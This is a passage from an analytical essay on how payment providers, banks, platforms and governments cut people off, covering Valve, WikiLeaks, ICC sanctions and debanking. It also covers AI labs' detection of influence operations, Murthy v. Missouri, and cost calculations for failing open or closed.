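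These statements can nearly all be true. Mastercard's rule lets Mastercard decide what damages its brand, so a bank that might have to pay for a breach will read the rule broadly. The processor wants to keep the bank, and the shop wants to keep the processor, so each can add some caution without any of them ordering the removal of a particular game. The messages between Valve and its processors would show which company added the most caution, but the developers of the removed games have no right to see them.

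Pressing companies to drop offensive products is ordinary free speech, as defenders of the campaign can point out, but its effect depends on whom the campaigners press. If they persuade shoppers to boycott Steam, Valve loses the business of people who object to the games, whereas persuading the payment companies stops everybody from buying them.

### WikiLeaks and Operation Choke Point

Governments have benefited from the same chain of caution. In December 2010, days after WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables, PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations to it, although no court had convicted it of a crime. PayPal cited a State Department letter calling the publication illegal, but the department had sent that letter to WikiLeaks, not PayPal. The Treasury later said it had no grounds to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list.

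WikiLeaks claimed in 2011 that the payment companies' blockade had cost it 95% of its revenue. The government had issued no order to the companies, so there was none to challenge. The most notable legal victory came from a contract dispute in Iceland, where the supreme court ruled in 2013 that Valitor, which processed card payments there, had to reopen the donation channel.

Operation Choke Point, which the US Department of Justice began in 2013, put pressure on banks more systematically in order to stop businesses that defrauded consumers, especially some online lenders. Investigators focused on banks because such firms close and reopen under new names, while the banks that handle their payments remain in business. The approach caught misconduct. In 2014, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million over claims that it had ignored clear signs of fraud.

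Lawful businesses complained that banks were dropping them too. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, had published a list of merchant types it associated with high risk, which included sellers of firearms and tobacco alongside Ponzi schemes. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014. Its inspector general found no evidence that the agency had used the list to target banks, but a bank that expects an inspection may drop a gun shop without being asked. The Justice Department ended the operation in 2017.

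### Sanctions on court officials

American sanctions on the ICC show how far this reaches when the state does give an order. President Trump authorised them in February 2025 over what the White House called "illegitimate and baseless actions" against America and Israel. By 18 December, the US had sanctioned eight judges, the chief prosecutor and both deputy prosecutors, according to *The Sanctioning of Law* (Kai Ambos, Verfassungsblog, 2025). American companies and citizens may not provide services to any of them.

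Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, immediately lost the use of her credit cards, and an e-book she had bought disappeared from her device. The chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his bank accounts and court email address, according to the Associated Press. Microsoft, which provided the email, has denied suspending its services to the court itself. Corlin's *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge's daily life into a nightmare* reports that the French judge Nicolas Guillou booked a hotel in France through Expedia, an American company, which cancelled the booking within hours. Guillou can't use most credit cards in Europe because Visa and Mastercard dominate the market.

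European firms that American law doesn't bind have refused the officials too. Ambos gives the example of a European bank that closes an account because it fears for its business in the US. The rule for the cheapest threshold explains why. Suppose closing a judge's account costs the bank €200 a year in fees, and a quarrel with Washington could cost it €100 million. The bank saves money by closing the account whenever it sees a chance of trouble above

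200 / (200 + 100,000,000) ≈ 0.0002%,

or one in 500,000. Its lawyers could hardly promise anything safer than that. Ambos also reports that Francesca Albanese, a sanctioned United Nations expert, lost her account at the Italian Banca Etica, whose manager regretted the closure and asked politicians to act.

The effects also reached people who had not been sanctioned themselves. Courthouse News' *Sanctioned for justice* covers a report by the Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a network of campaign groups. In it, Khan describes how a transfer to his ex-wife for their children led her bank to freeze her account. A friend of the judge Beti Hohler sent her a Christmas present through Amazon and then found his own accounts suspended. Guillou worries most about officials who have not been sanctioned but will avoid certain decisions out of fear. If he is right, the threat influences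 many more people than the actual refusals of service do.

The EU's blocking regulation of 1996 addresses a similar problem. It forbids European firms to comply with certain American sanctions, at first mainly those on Cuba and Iran. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to Telekom Deutschland, which had ended its contracts with an Iranian bank. The court ruled that a firm may end such a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the sanctions, it has to prove that it had another motive. This helps when outsiders can't tell one kind of refusal from another, because the burden of proof falls on the company, which knows why it refused.

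A court can undo the termination only if doing so wouldn't harm the firm disproportionately. The EU had also not extended the regulation to the ICC sanctions when the Coalition published its report. Ambos suspects the EU feared provoking sanctions on the whole ICC. Guillou has called for European substitutes, including a digital euro.

### The American campaign against "debanking"

While the US was cutting these officials off from banks, it was also trying to protect Americans' access to financial services. In August 2025 Trump signed an order against "debanking", the refusal of financial services because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful business. On 26 March 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who had earlier warned Google about Gmail, wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe, warning that they could break consumer law if they refused customers in ways that went against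 their own terms or customers' reasonable expectations. Phillips and colleagues note that Stripe promises in its terms not to discriminate over political views, which would make a breach easier to challenge. Stripe had stopped processing payments for Trump's campaign after the Capitol riot in January 2021.

In October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest American banks, reported that all nine banks it reviewed had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that could disadvantage customers for their beliefs or lawful business. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) lists coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets among the restricted sectors.

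Some of the cases are convincing. PNC refused credit to a media company in 2021 after an employee called its conservative owners' views "very contrary to PNC's beliefs/values". Capital One turned away both abortion-rights groups and a gun-rights group. *OCC says nine largest US banks engaged in debanking practices* (Mullick, 2026) mentions a bank-owned payment processor that closed the account of a shop selling Trump merchandise. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, called the evidence "irrefutable". The OCC read nearly 100,000 complaints, but complaints can't show what share of refusals were political, and the OCC acknowledged that it couldn't measure how common the practice was. Not every case is convincing. TD Bank had worried about an anti-immigration group's views, but the group withdrew its loan application because it didn't qualify.

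JPMorgan replied that its policies forbid political and religious discrimination and that it had improved its practices. It also agreed with the administration that years of regulatory scrutiny had made banks too cautious. The Bank Policy Institute, speaking for several of the other banks, supported focusing on "material financial risk" instead of reputation. The banks' defence is somewhat plausible given Choke Point, but it doesn't explain the remark at PNC.

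Only some parts of this campaign reduce leverage. Federal regulators are giving up the power to criticise a bank for keeping customers who might harm its reputation, and this does reduce leverage because it removes one way officials could get a bank to drop a legal business. The FDIC's board approved a final rule on this in April 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

The rest mostly changes who holds the power. The OCC now considers a bank's record on debanking when it decides on licences, and the FTC can threaten to investigate. Refused customers still have no right to a reason, and finding another bank is no easier, so *V* and *R* have not changed. Bank of America tried to win back a private prison company after Trump returned to office, though the OCC found that the reputational risks had hardly changed. The bank seems to have responded to the new government much as banks responded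 to the old one. According to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, banks must obey today's rules but risk having the same regulators punish them for it later.

The president is also an interested party. He sued JPMorgan in January 2026, alleging that it had closed his accounts for political reasons, which the bank denies. Ferguson warned the payment companies in his letters that dropping Americans to satisfy a foreign government might be illegal, a protection that the judges in The Hague did not have with their own banks.

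Supporters can fairly answer that a regulator acts in public and under law, whereas Visa is not accountable to voters. The OCC also reported cases involving liberal customers. But the FTC's theory that such discrimination is "unfair" is untested in court, and a federal court rejected a similar theory from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A penalty imposed on behalf of a customer whom the administration dislikes would be a better sign of good faith, but the OCC announced no fines.

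### Would all this happen without AI?

A sceptic can say that none of these cases needed artificial intelligence. Executives cut off WikiLeaks, sanctions are lists of names, and a simple program can check whether a newsletter carries the right authentication records. On this view, the providers had power because they were hard to replace, and a regulator who audits the filters but ignores the market will miss nearly all of that power.

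In these cases the sceptic is right, but AI makes three features of them worse. The first is the cost of refusing customers, which AI lowers. Suppose a bank tells a processor with a million customers to drop every shop that sells a certain legal product. At ten minutes a shop, reading their websites takes about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 100 people. A language model that costs one cent a shop can do it for $10,000. Until now, a small shop that broke an obscure policy was fairly safe because nobody would look. Cheaper checks can also spare people. Itch.io hid all its adult games because it couldn't check them individually in time, and a model might have found the few with the disputed themes. The processor decides whether to use the savings to be more precise or to refuse more people.

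Learned filters also make the reasons for a decision harder to find than written policies do. Gamba and colleagues contrast them with EasyList, the public list of rules behind many ad blockers, which anyone can read, dispute, or copy and change. The OCC could establish what happened at PNC because an employee had put the reason in words, but a fraud score comes with no such explanation. An investigator can change the score's inputs and run it again, as with the hidden category, which is impossible with an employee's decision, but this requires access.

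Finally, a provider can use a fraud score to justify excluding almost anyone on security grounds. The OCC accepted that money-laundering rules can justify turning a customer away, but warned that banks could use compliance as a "pretext". Providers could abuse fraud scores in the same way, and could claim that explaining a score would help criminals, which is sometimes true. None of the cases here shows a provider disguising a political refusal as a fraud score, so this risk remains hypothetical. The Telekom Deutschland ruling suggests that when a pattern of refusals points to a policy, a court could require the provider to produce the scores and the fraud losses that justify them.

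## Judging defences against influence operations that can be withdrawn

If a payment processor stopped looking for stolen cards, cardholders and banks would soon complain. A social network that gave up looking for influence operations would save its investigators' salaries and might get no complaints, because few readers would notice. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, but it doesn't tell them how many investigators to employ. The main danger with influence operations is therefore that a company loses interest in the work or lets a government decide what it looks for.

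### Who looks for influence operations in 2026

Meta has the longest public record among the platforms. It says the networks it has removed since 2017 came from 81 countries, most often Russia (53 networks), Iran (41) and China (14). The ranking partly reflects where Meta's investigators have looked.

AI laboratories now watch for misuse of their own models, and they can see an operation earlier than a platform, which sees only the finished posts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also had it edit status reports, which revealed a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government.

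An AI company's records show only part of an influence operation. Operators use several companies' models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges, and someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer leaves no record with any AI company. Many requests also look innocent, since campaigners and propagandists both ask for help translating political posts.

The companies therefore rely on one another. According to Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), Meta began investigating one network early in 2025 after a tip from Google's threat analysts, and found links to activity that OpenAI and Microsoft had already exposed. If one of these companies closed its threat team, the others would catch less and might not know why.

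### How OpenAI and Meta exposed the Burke Institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives an unusually full account of one case. OpenAI began by investigating some AI-generated social media posts. The ChatGPT users behind them wrote their prompts in Russian, although OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. They asked for comments, mostly in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that the writers were Russian. Requests for comments are ordinary, but that last instruction is strong evidence of deceit, and only OpenAI could see it.

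The investigators then matched the generated text to posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Much of it promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. Some accounts bore the institute's name, while others appeared to belong to ordinary people but did little except post its articles. Activity on Telegram also linked the users. One wrote posts for a German channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck") that attacked Ukraine and the German government. Another designed logos for a dozen channels, including Lahme Ente, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the channels.

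The institute's website did not come from ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 articles by the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. One, on migration, was attributed to an Australian professor of food science. Another called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light, which suggests machine translation from Russian or a related language.

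OpenAI banned the users and passed information to Meta. Meta removed seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts, and traced them to Russia. It also found AI-generated videos of invented analysts talking to the camera, and fake research papers that the operators had posted on real academic sites. The institute's own website stayed online.

Outsiders could check much of this because OpenAI published copied articles alongside the originals. A Fortune reporter did so in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which quotes a George Washington University professor whom the site listed as an expert but who denied any association with it. Other listed experts had died before the institute existed. After OpenAI's announcement, the site replaced the name on the migration article with that of one of the article's real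 authors.

The institute insisted that it was a legitimate think tank and argued that other people's use of its publications doesn't prove that they work with it. That argument doesn't explain the copied articles. It is a fairer reply to the claim of a Russian connection, which depends on prompts and login records that only the companies hold. OpenAI itself could not determine how a few people in Israel who had represented the institute were related to the operators in Russia. Meta also found a Russian connection in its own data, which strengthens the claim, although its investigation started from OpenAI's tip.

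Few people seem to have paid attention. Meta counted about 200 followers for the Pages and 200 for the Instagram accounts, despite $6,400 of advertising, but the Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of the third category on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported a far more successful Russian operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that recruited people in Latin America, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators also circulated forged documents, presented as leaks, to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of their claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers and officials responded.

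OpenAI rated this operation in the fifth category, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to make campaign material. If they had written those reports without ChatGPT, OpenAI might have missed its most serious case.

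### Why counts of removed accounts don't measure success

Companies usually announce how many accounts they removed, but the networks in Meta's August 2026 report show that this number has little relation to an operation's audience.

| Network | Accounts and Pages removed | Followers | Followers per item removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain, aimed at France and Africa | 38 | 189,600 | about 5,000 |
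| Iran, aimed at the United States | 35 | 79,400 | about 2,300 |
| Israel, aimed at several countries | 1,263 | 280,500 | about 220 |
| Burke Institute | 24 | 400 | about 17 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria, aimed at Europe and the United States | 88 | 500 | about 6 |

The follower figures add Facebook and Instagram together, so they count some people twice, and some followers may be fake. Even so, the Israeli network had only about one and a half times as many followers as the French and Spanish one, yet Meta removed 33 times as many items from it. Many of the Israeli accounts were bots used to make other accounts look popular. A platform that wanted to report a large number of removals could concentrate on networks like this and leave the small, influential ones alone.

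A change in the total is just as hard to interpret. If Meta removed 60 networks one year and 50 the next, operators might have run fewer networks, or Meta might have found a smaller share of them. If there were 100 networks in the first year and 125 in the second, the detection rate would have fallen from 60% to 40%.

In principle, two companies could estimate how many networks they both missed with the method ecologists use to count fish. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose a platform finds 40 networks, a laboratory finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The platform has found 12 of the laboratory's 30 networks, or 40%. If the two work independently, the platform's 40 networks are probably about 40% of a total of 100.

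If the platform found six of those 12 only because the laboratory told it about them, then without the tips it would have found 34 networks, including six of the laboratory's 30 (20%), which implies a total of 170. The companies would have to record which discoveries began as tips, or their cooperation would make detection look better than it is. Networks that hide well from one company may also hide well from the other, in which case even 170 is too low.

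Removal also doesn't last, and Meta itself concludes that disruption "rarely eliminates" threats. Its longest-running Russian opponent, Doppelganger, copies the websites of real newspapers. Doppelganger stopped advertising on Meta's platforms in late January 2026, came back in March to target Hungary before its election, and had returned to France and Germany by late May. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes how an operation the company had exposed in October 2024 came back and also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. Forcing operators to start again uses up their time and money, which is a real benefit, but a count of removed accounts doesn't measure how much.

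Companies also choose which operations to publicise. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) exposed Chinese accounts that had used ChatGPT in campaigns on subjects including American data centres. OpenAI needs those data centres, so it benefits if people associate opposition to them with China. That doesn't make its findings false. However, PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* noted that the operation had achieved "basically nothing", and readers can't tell how many equally ineffective operations on other subjects OpenAI left out.

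### Defences that companies, governments and universities dropped

Outsiders can do some of this work if they can see what is spreading. CrowdTangle, a tool that Facebook bought in 2016, let journalists and researchers search public posts and see which were attracting the most reactions. Meta closed it in August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election. Meta argued that CrowdTangle gave a misleading picture because it didn't show how many people had seen a post, but the company could have fixed that flaw by adding view counts.

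The replacement, the Meta Content Library, does show view counts, and it includes an archive of the influence networks that Meta has removed. But researchers have to apply for access, and most commercial newsrooms don't qualify. So a journalist who suspects there is a network that Meta hasn't found has lost one of the best ways to look for it.

On 7 January 2025, Meta ended its partnership with outside fact-checkers in the United States and replaced them with notes written by users. It also dropped some restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender, and limited automatic removal of posts for lesser violations. Zuckerberg admitted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff", but said that it would also take down fewer innocent people's posts. His case was reasonable, since Meta estimated at the time that one or two of every ten removals might be mistakes.

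Meta kept its rules on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which don't depend on content, so ending fact-checking weakened its defences against influence operations only indirectly. Fact-checkers could label a false story even if nobody had discovered the network spreading it, so ending their work removed a second chance to limit the damage. Meta also started reporting on threats less often. Meta (2026) lists reports for December 2024, February 2025 and May 2025, then none until December 2025, and the reports are now half-yearly. Outside researchers therefore have to wait longer for the technical traces of an operation, even if Meta investigates as much as before.

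The American government withdrew more completely. In late 2024 Congress stopped funding the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, and in April 2025 the department closed the center's successor. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, citing more urgent priorities and the risk of political abuse. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect elections, put staff who worked on disinformation on leave. France, by contrast, has run Viginum, a state agency that detects foreign influence operations, since 2021.

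The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had studied many influence operations, lost most of its staff in 2024. It had spent the previous year answering lawsuits and congressional subpoenas from critics who accused it of helping to censor conservatives. Stanford denied that it was closing the group because of outside pressure. Whatever the reason, other universities could see that defending this research might be expensive.

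### Has anyone measured the effect?

Nobody seems to have measured whether these withdrawals let more influence operations succeed. The available figures concern other kinds of content.

Meta's main measure is *prevalence*, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. A year after the January 2025 changes, Meta reported that prevalence was steady for most kinds of violation. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in one quarter. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to changes in how its reviewers label samples.

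These numbers are weak evidence that the changes did no harm. A post that Meta no longer prohibits stops counting as a violation, so loosening a rule can lower prevalence even as people see more of the same material. Prevalence also can't be used to detect an influence operation, because reviewers judge sampled posts individually and don't look at links between accounts.

There is little sign that Meta became much more accurate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* estimated that about one removal in ten was a mistake, which was at the lower end of the January estimate. In the following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

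Critics have produced a more alarming figure. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* covers a 2026 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had opposed the changes. The study examined abuse aimed at American elected officials. A fourfold rise is hard to dismiss, but political violence was also growing during the period, which could have led to more threats under any rules. Comparing Meta with a platform whose rules had stayed the same would help separate the two causes.

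A researcher could use the same idea to study influence operations. Meta at first ended fact-checking only in the United States, so the researcher could take false stories that a known network had spread in several countries and compare how long the stories kept circulating in the United States and in countries that still had fact-checkers. This would require data on views, which Meta controls.

### One database for many platforms

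Companies can make a defence harder to abandon by sharing it, since a platform that cuts its own team can still use what others have found. The oldest example began in 2009, when Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA to detect images of child sexual abuse. It reduces a picture to a digital fingerprint that matches those of other copies, even after small changes. A platform can compare each upload with a database of known fingerprints and block a match without anyone having to look at the image again.

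*The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) describes how this model spread. In 2016, social media companies hesitated to build a similar database for terrorist images and videos because people disagree about who is a terrorist. One technology executive feared that once governments heard of it "they would all come knocking". After the attacks in Paris and Brussels, European lawmakers threatened legislation, and by the end of that year the companies had announced the database. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which the companies created, runs it.

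Douek calls such arrangements *content cartels*, meaning that platforms cooperate to remove material or people without adequate oversight. Platforms that might have chosen different rules adopt a common standard, and someone whose post disappears from all of them can't easily find out who added it to the list. She also warns that each success encourages people to extend the model to less clear-cut material. By 2020, politicians and researchers were citing the database of child abuse images as a precedent for joint action against disinformation, manipulated videos and hate speech.

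A mistake in a shared list can spread to everyone who uses it. In 2008, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that lists images of child abuse, added the cover of the Scorpions album *Virgin Killer* to its list. British internet providers that used the list blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in Britain could not edit any page on Wikipedia. The foundation reversed its decision within days, but the mistake was easy to notice because Wikipedia is famous.

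Terrorist videos are a harder problem, because a fingerprint identifies a file, not the reason for posting it. A militant group may post a video of a killing as propaganda, and a human rights group may post the same video as evidence. If the militants' copy goes into the database, any platform that removes matches automatically will remove both. The forum has since become a separate non-profit with an outside advisory committee. That answers part of Douek's criticism, but the committee doesn't replace someone who checks entries and hears complaints.

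The best argument for concentration is that small platforms could not defend against influence operations alone. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, pointed out that a new company overrun by Nazis has almost nobody to call for help. Influence operations also move between services. One suspected Russian campaign in 2019 used more than 30 platforms in nine languages, and smaller companies sometimes took months to find accounts connected to networks that others had already removed. Breaking up the largest platforms would make it harder for companies to coordinate against such campaigns.

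Douek accepts most of this, and wants cooperation to have outside supervision. Supervision is most needed where a match triggers removal automatically. When OpenAI told Meta about the Burke Institute, Meta investigated the accounts itself before removing them, so it could have caught a mistake by OpenAI. That safeguard depends on Meta keeping enough investigators to check the tips it receives. A small forum with no investigators would have to accept the tip or ignore it.

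### Murthy v. Missouri

Governments often know things about foreign operations that companies can't find out, and they can also punish a company that ignores their advice. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the Biden administration, alleging that officials had pressured and encouraged platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19, the 2020 election and a laptop belonging to Biden's son Hunter. Some of these events took place before Biden became president.

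The federal trial judge in Louisiana ordered many officials to stop such contacts while the case continued. An appeals court narrowed the order but found that "unrelenting pressure" from certain officials had probably led platforms to suppress millions of lawful posts. On 26 June 2024, the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion, quoted by the National Constitution Center, decided the case on standing, the question of whether the plaintiffs were entitled to sue.

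To have *standing*, the right to bring a case in a federal court, a plaintiff must show a specific injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order about the future, they also had to show that officials were likely to harm them again. The majority found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions, according to Howe's *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts about Covid-19 and had often used their own judgement. Jill Hines, a health activist who had the strongest claim, could barely connect past restrictions to the government and couldn't show a substantial risk of new ones. The Court therefore never decided whether officials had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

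Harm can occur even when its cause is hard to trace. Suppose platforms would have removed 900,000 of a million posts on their own, and pressure from officials raised this to 950,000. The officials would be responsible for 50,000 removals, but the chance that they caused any particular removal would be only 1 in 19. No individual author could prove a case, even though the government had silenced thousands of people.

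Three justices dissented because they thought at least one plaintiff had standing and deserved protection. National Review's *Supreme Court Turns a Blind Eye to Federal Authorities Pressuring Social-Media Companies* (2024) argued that the ruling lets presidents do through vague pressure what Congress could not do by law. It contrasted the ruling with a unanimous decision a month earlier, in which the Court told officials not to suppress speech by pressuring companies that do business with the speaker. Officials did apply pressure in at least some cases. Zuckerberg wrote to Congress in August 2024 that Biden officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to censor Covid-19 posts, and that he regretted not having objected more openly.

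People who defended the contacts also worried that platforms would lose warnings from the government. Meta reported in November 2023 that federal agencies had stopped sharing information with it about foreign election interference in July, the month of the trial judge's order. An official who tells Facebook that a page belongs to Russian intelligence is not silencing an American opinion, although the warning would be improper if it came with a threat. The majority also thought many of the trial judge's findings were "clearly erroneous".

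### What has changed since the ruling

The Trump administration agreed with the plaintiffs that its predecessor had censored Americans, so the two sides settled in March 2026. One plaintiff, Jay Bhattacharya, had by then left the case to run a health agency that was among the defendants. The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana lasts ten years and forbids the Surgeon General, CISA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to threaten platforms to get lawful posts removed. All three may still give companies information and tell them that a post is wrong.

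The ban is much narrower than its supporters suggest. It covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube, and it doesn't bind the White House or the FBI. If an agency breaks the ban, a judge can only order the agency to retract the offending statement.

*Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, 2026) presents the settlement as a finding that the government censored Americans. Under the settlement's own terms, nobody may treat it as an admission. DiResta (2026) argues in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* that it records an agreement between parties who wanted the same result. She has a stake in the dispute as a former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, but the settlement's text supports her on this point.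 The text doesn't show that the plaintiffs were wrong, because no court has ruled on the question.

A second settlement, in April 2026, ended a lawsuit by the conservative outlets The Daily Wire and The Federalist. It bars the State Department until 2036 from funding or promoting tools meant to suppress or fact-check Americans' lawful speech. The department may still work against foreign operations, but foreign operators pose as Americans and promote genuine American articles, so officials who fund a detection tool can't be sure that it will never affect domestic speech. They may decide it is safest to fund nothing. In May, the Department of Justice (2026) settled a further lawsuit over pressure on social media companies.

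None of these agreements would stop an administration from pressing companies to moderate less. Meta announced its January 2025 changes two weeks before Trump returned to office. When a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to Trump's past threats, Trump answered, "Probably." Zuckerberg had also complained about fact-checkers and wrongful removals, and may have wanted the changes anyway. A fact-checker who lost work would have to prove that Meta would have kept the programme without the pressure, and Hines could not provide that kind of proof.

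## Choosing safeguards

People who, like Hines, can't prove their case in court need protection that works without a lawsuit. No single measure covers every risk. A second filter doesn't help a shop that its bank finds embarrassing, and a right of appeal is useless during a ten-hour outage. A regulator or customer should therefore identify the largest risk before paying for a safeguard, especially since most safeguards create new problems.

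### Updates that go wrong

A provider that uses *staged release* sends each update to a small share of its traffic and watches for errors before sending it to everyone. Cloudflare adopted this for most settings changes after its two outages in late 2025. Suppose an update goes to 1% of traffic, to another 9% after 15 minutes, and to the rest 15 minutes later. If someone notices a fault within the first 15 minutes, it has reached 1% of traffic instead of all of it. But a good update arrives 28 minutes late on average, and any attack it would have stopped continues in the meantime.

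Wrongful blocks are harder to notice than crashes at the first stage. A provider that scores 10 million payments a day sees about 1,040 from the first 1% of customers in 15 minutes, and normally blocks about six of them. If a faulty rule doubled that to 12, an alarm set to go off at 12 blocks would miss the fault 46% of the time. It would also go off for one good update in 50. Over four hours, the provider would see about 193 blocks instead of 97, a clear difference, but 99% of its customers would go without the new protection during that time. The short wait makes sense for an update against an attack in progress, and the long one for a general change, such as the link rule that caused Microsoft to quarantine legitimate mail for a week.

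The provider also needs to keep the last working version ready to load, which costs little. However, staff may not know which change caused the trouble. Cloudflare's engineers took more than two hours to find out, and they could have saved much of that time by reversing every recent change before looking for the cause. Going back to an old version doesn't correct the decisions that the faulty one made. The provider should therefore record which version blocked each item, so that it can find and release the items the faulty version blocked.

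A customer of these platforms can protect itself by keeping a fallback that its staff have practised using. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 card payments of $50 an hour, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its main filter catches 80 of these and its simple backup rules catch 60. Running on the backup for one hour a month lets through 20 more frauds each time, costing $12,000 a year, but the bank learns whether the switch works. Visa learned of the fault in its backup only when the backup failed to take over in 2018. The fallback must not depend on any component that could fail along with the main filter. Cloudflare's login page depended on such a component.

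### Failing open or closed

If the main filter and the fallback are both down, someone has to decide whether to let payments through. Suppose that in one hour shoppers attempt 1,000,000 card payments of $50 each. If the filter fails open, letting every payment through, fraud rises to 0.3% of payments. If it fails closed, blocking every payment, some shoppers come back later, but shops permanently lose 40% of the sales, on which they would have made a 5% profit.

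| | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | $50,000,000 × 0.3% | $150,000 |
| Fail closed | $50,000,000 × 40% × 5% | $1,000,000 |

Failing open costs much less. Failing closed saves money only if fraud would otherwise rise above 2% of payments, or 20,000 fraudulent payments in an hour. That threshold is the share of sales lost by closing (40%) multiplied by the profit margin (5%). Businesses with higher margins should be even more willing to fail open, since the threshold rises to 12% at a 30% margin.

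Some payments are worth stopping even though the average one is not. Suppose 5% of the money is spent on gift cards and similar goods that thieves can easily resell, and 4% of that spending would be fraudulent. Those purchases would account for $100,000 of the $150,000 in fraud. Refusing only them would cost $50,000 in lost profit, so the total cost of the hour would fall from $150,000 to $100,000. Once the filter is working again, the provider can also score the hour's payments, and shops can cancel suspicious orders that they haven't yet sent.

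The calculation assumes that criminals don't know about the outage. If they did, they could save up stolen cards for it, and fraud might exceed 2%.

Bank transfers are different because nobody can rescore them afterwards and get the money back. EUbusiness' *Settlement in Seconds, Risk in Real Time* (2026) points out that instant payments defeat any control that relied on the delay before money arrived. A customer who can't send a transfer can usually send it later, so closing loses few transactions for good. Suppose the same hour brings 1,000,000 transfers of $500, and that holding one for an hour costs the payer and the recipient 50 cents in inconvenience. Holding them all costs $500,000, so it is worthwhile if scams would otherwise take more than 0.1% of the money, a twentieth of the break-even point for cards. If the bank holds only the 5% of transfers that go to someone the customer has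 never paid before, the cost falls to $25,000, which it recovers by preventing 50 scams.

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation, which is close to becoming law, will make this choice harder. Under the compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), a bank may not refuse an order that meets the terms of the customer's contract, but it must suspend one that it has objective reasons to suspect. If it fails to monitor a transfer that turns out to be fraudulent, it must refund the full amount. So a bank whose filter is broken risks having to refund fraudulent transfers if it lets payments through, and breaking the regulation if it stops them all. It also can't hold an instant transfer for an hour, because it must report a refusal within ten seconds. Its best option may be to refuse instant transfers to new payees and offer an ordinary transfer, which can take until the next business day.

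### When a second filter is worth paying for

Even an accurate second filter does little to protect honest users from the first filter's mistakes if both make the same ones, so the second should use different data and a different kind of model.

The filter in the first example of this kind blocked 800 frauds and 4,995 honest purchases. Suppose a second filter rescores only those blocked payments and approves half of the honest ones (about 2,500) and a tenth of the frauds (80). With payments of $50 and the same losses as above, each honest purchase it approves is worth $1 to the shop (50 × 40% × 5%) and each fraud costs $50, so the second filter earns about $2,500 and loses $4,000. For a shop with these margins, it pays only if it approves more than 50 honest purchases for each fraud.

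The result changes if the estimate also includes a dollar per wrongful refusal for the shopper's time and annoyance. The rescued purchases are then worth about $5,000, and the second filter is worthwhile overall, though the shop still has no reason to buy it. If the second filter relied on the first one's list and repeated 90% of its wrongful refusals, it would rescue only 500 purchases and be hard to justify by either measure.

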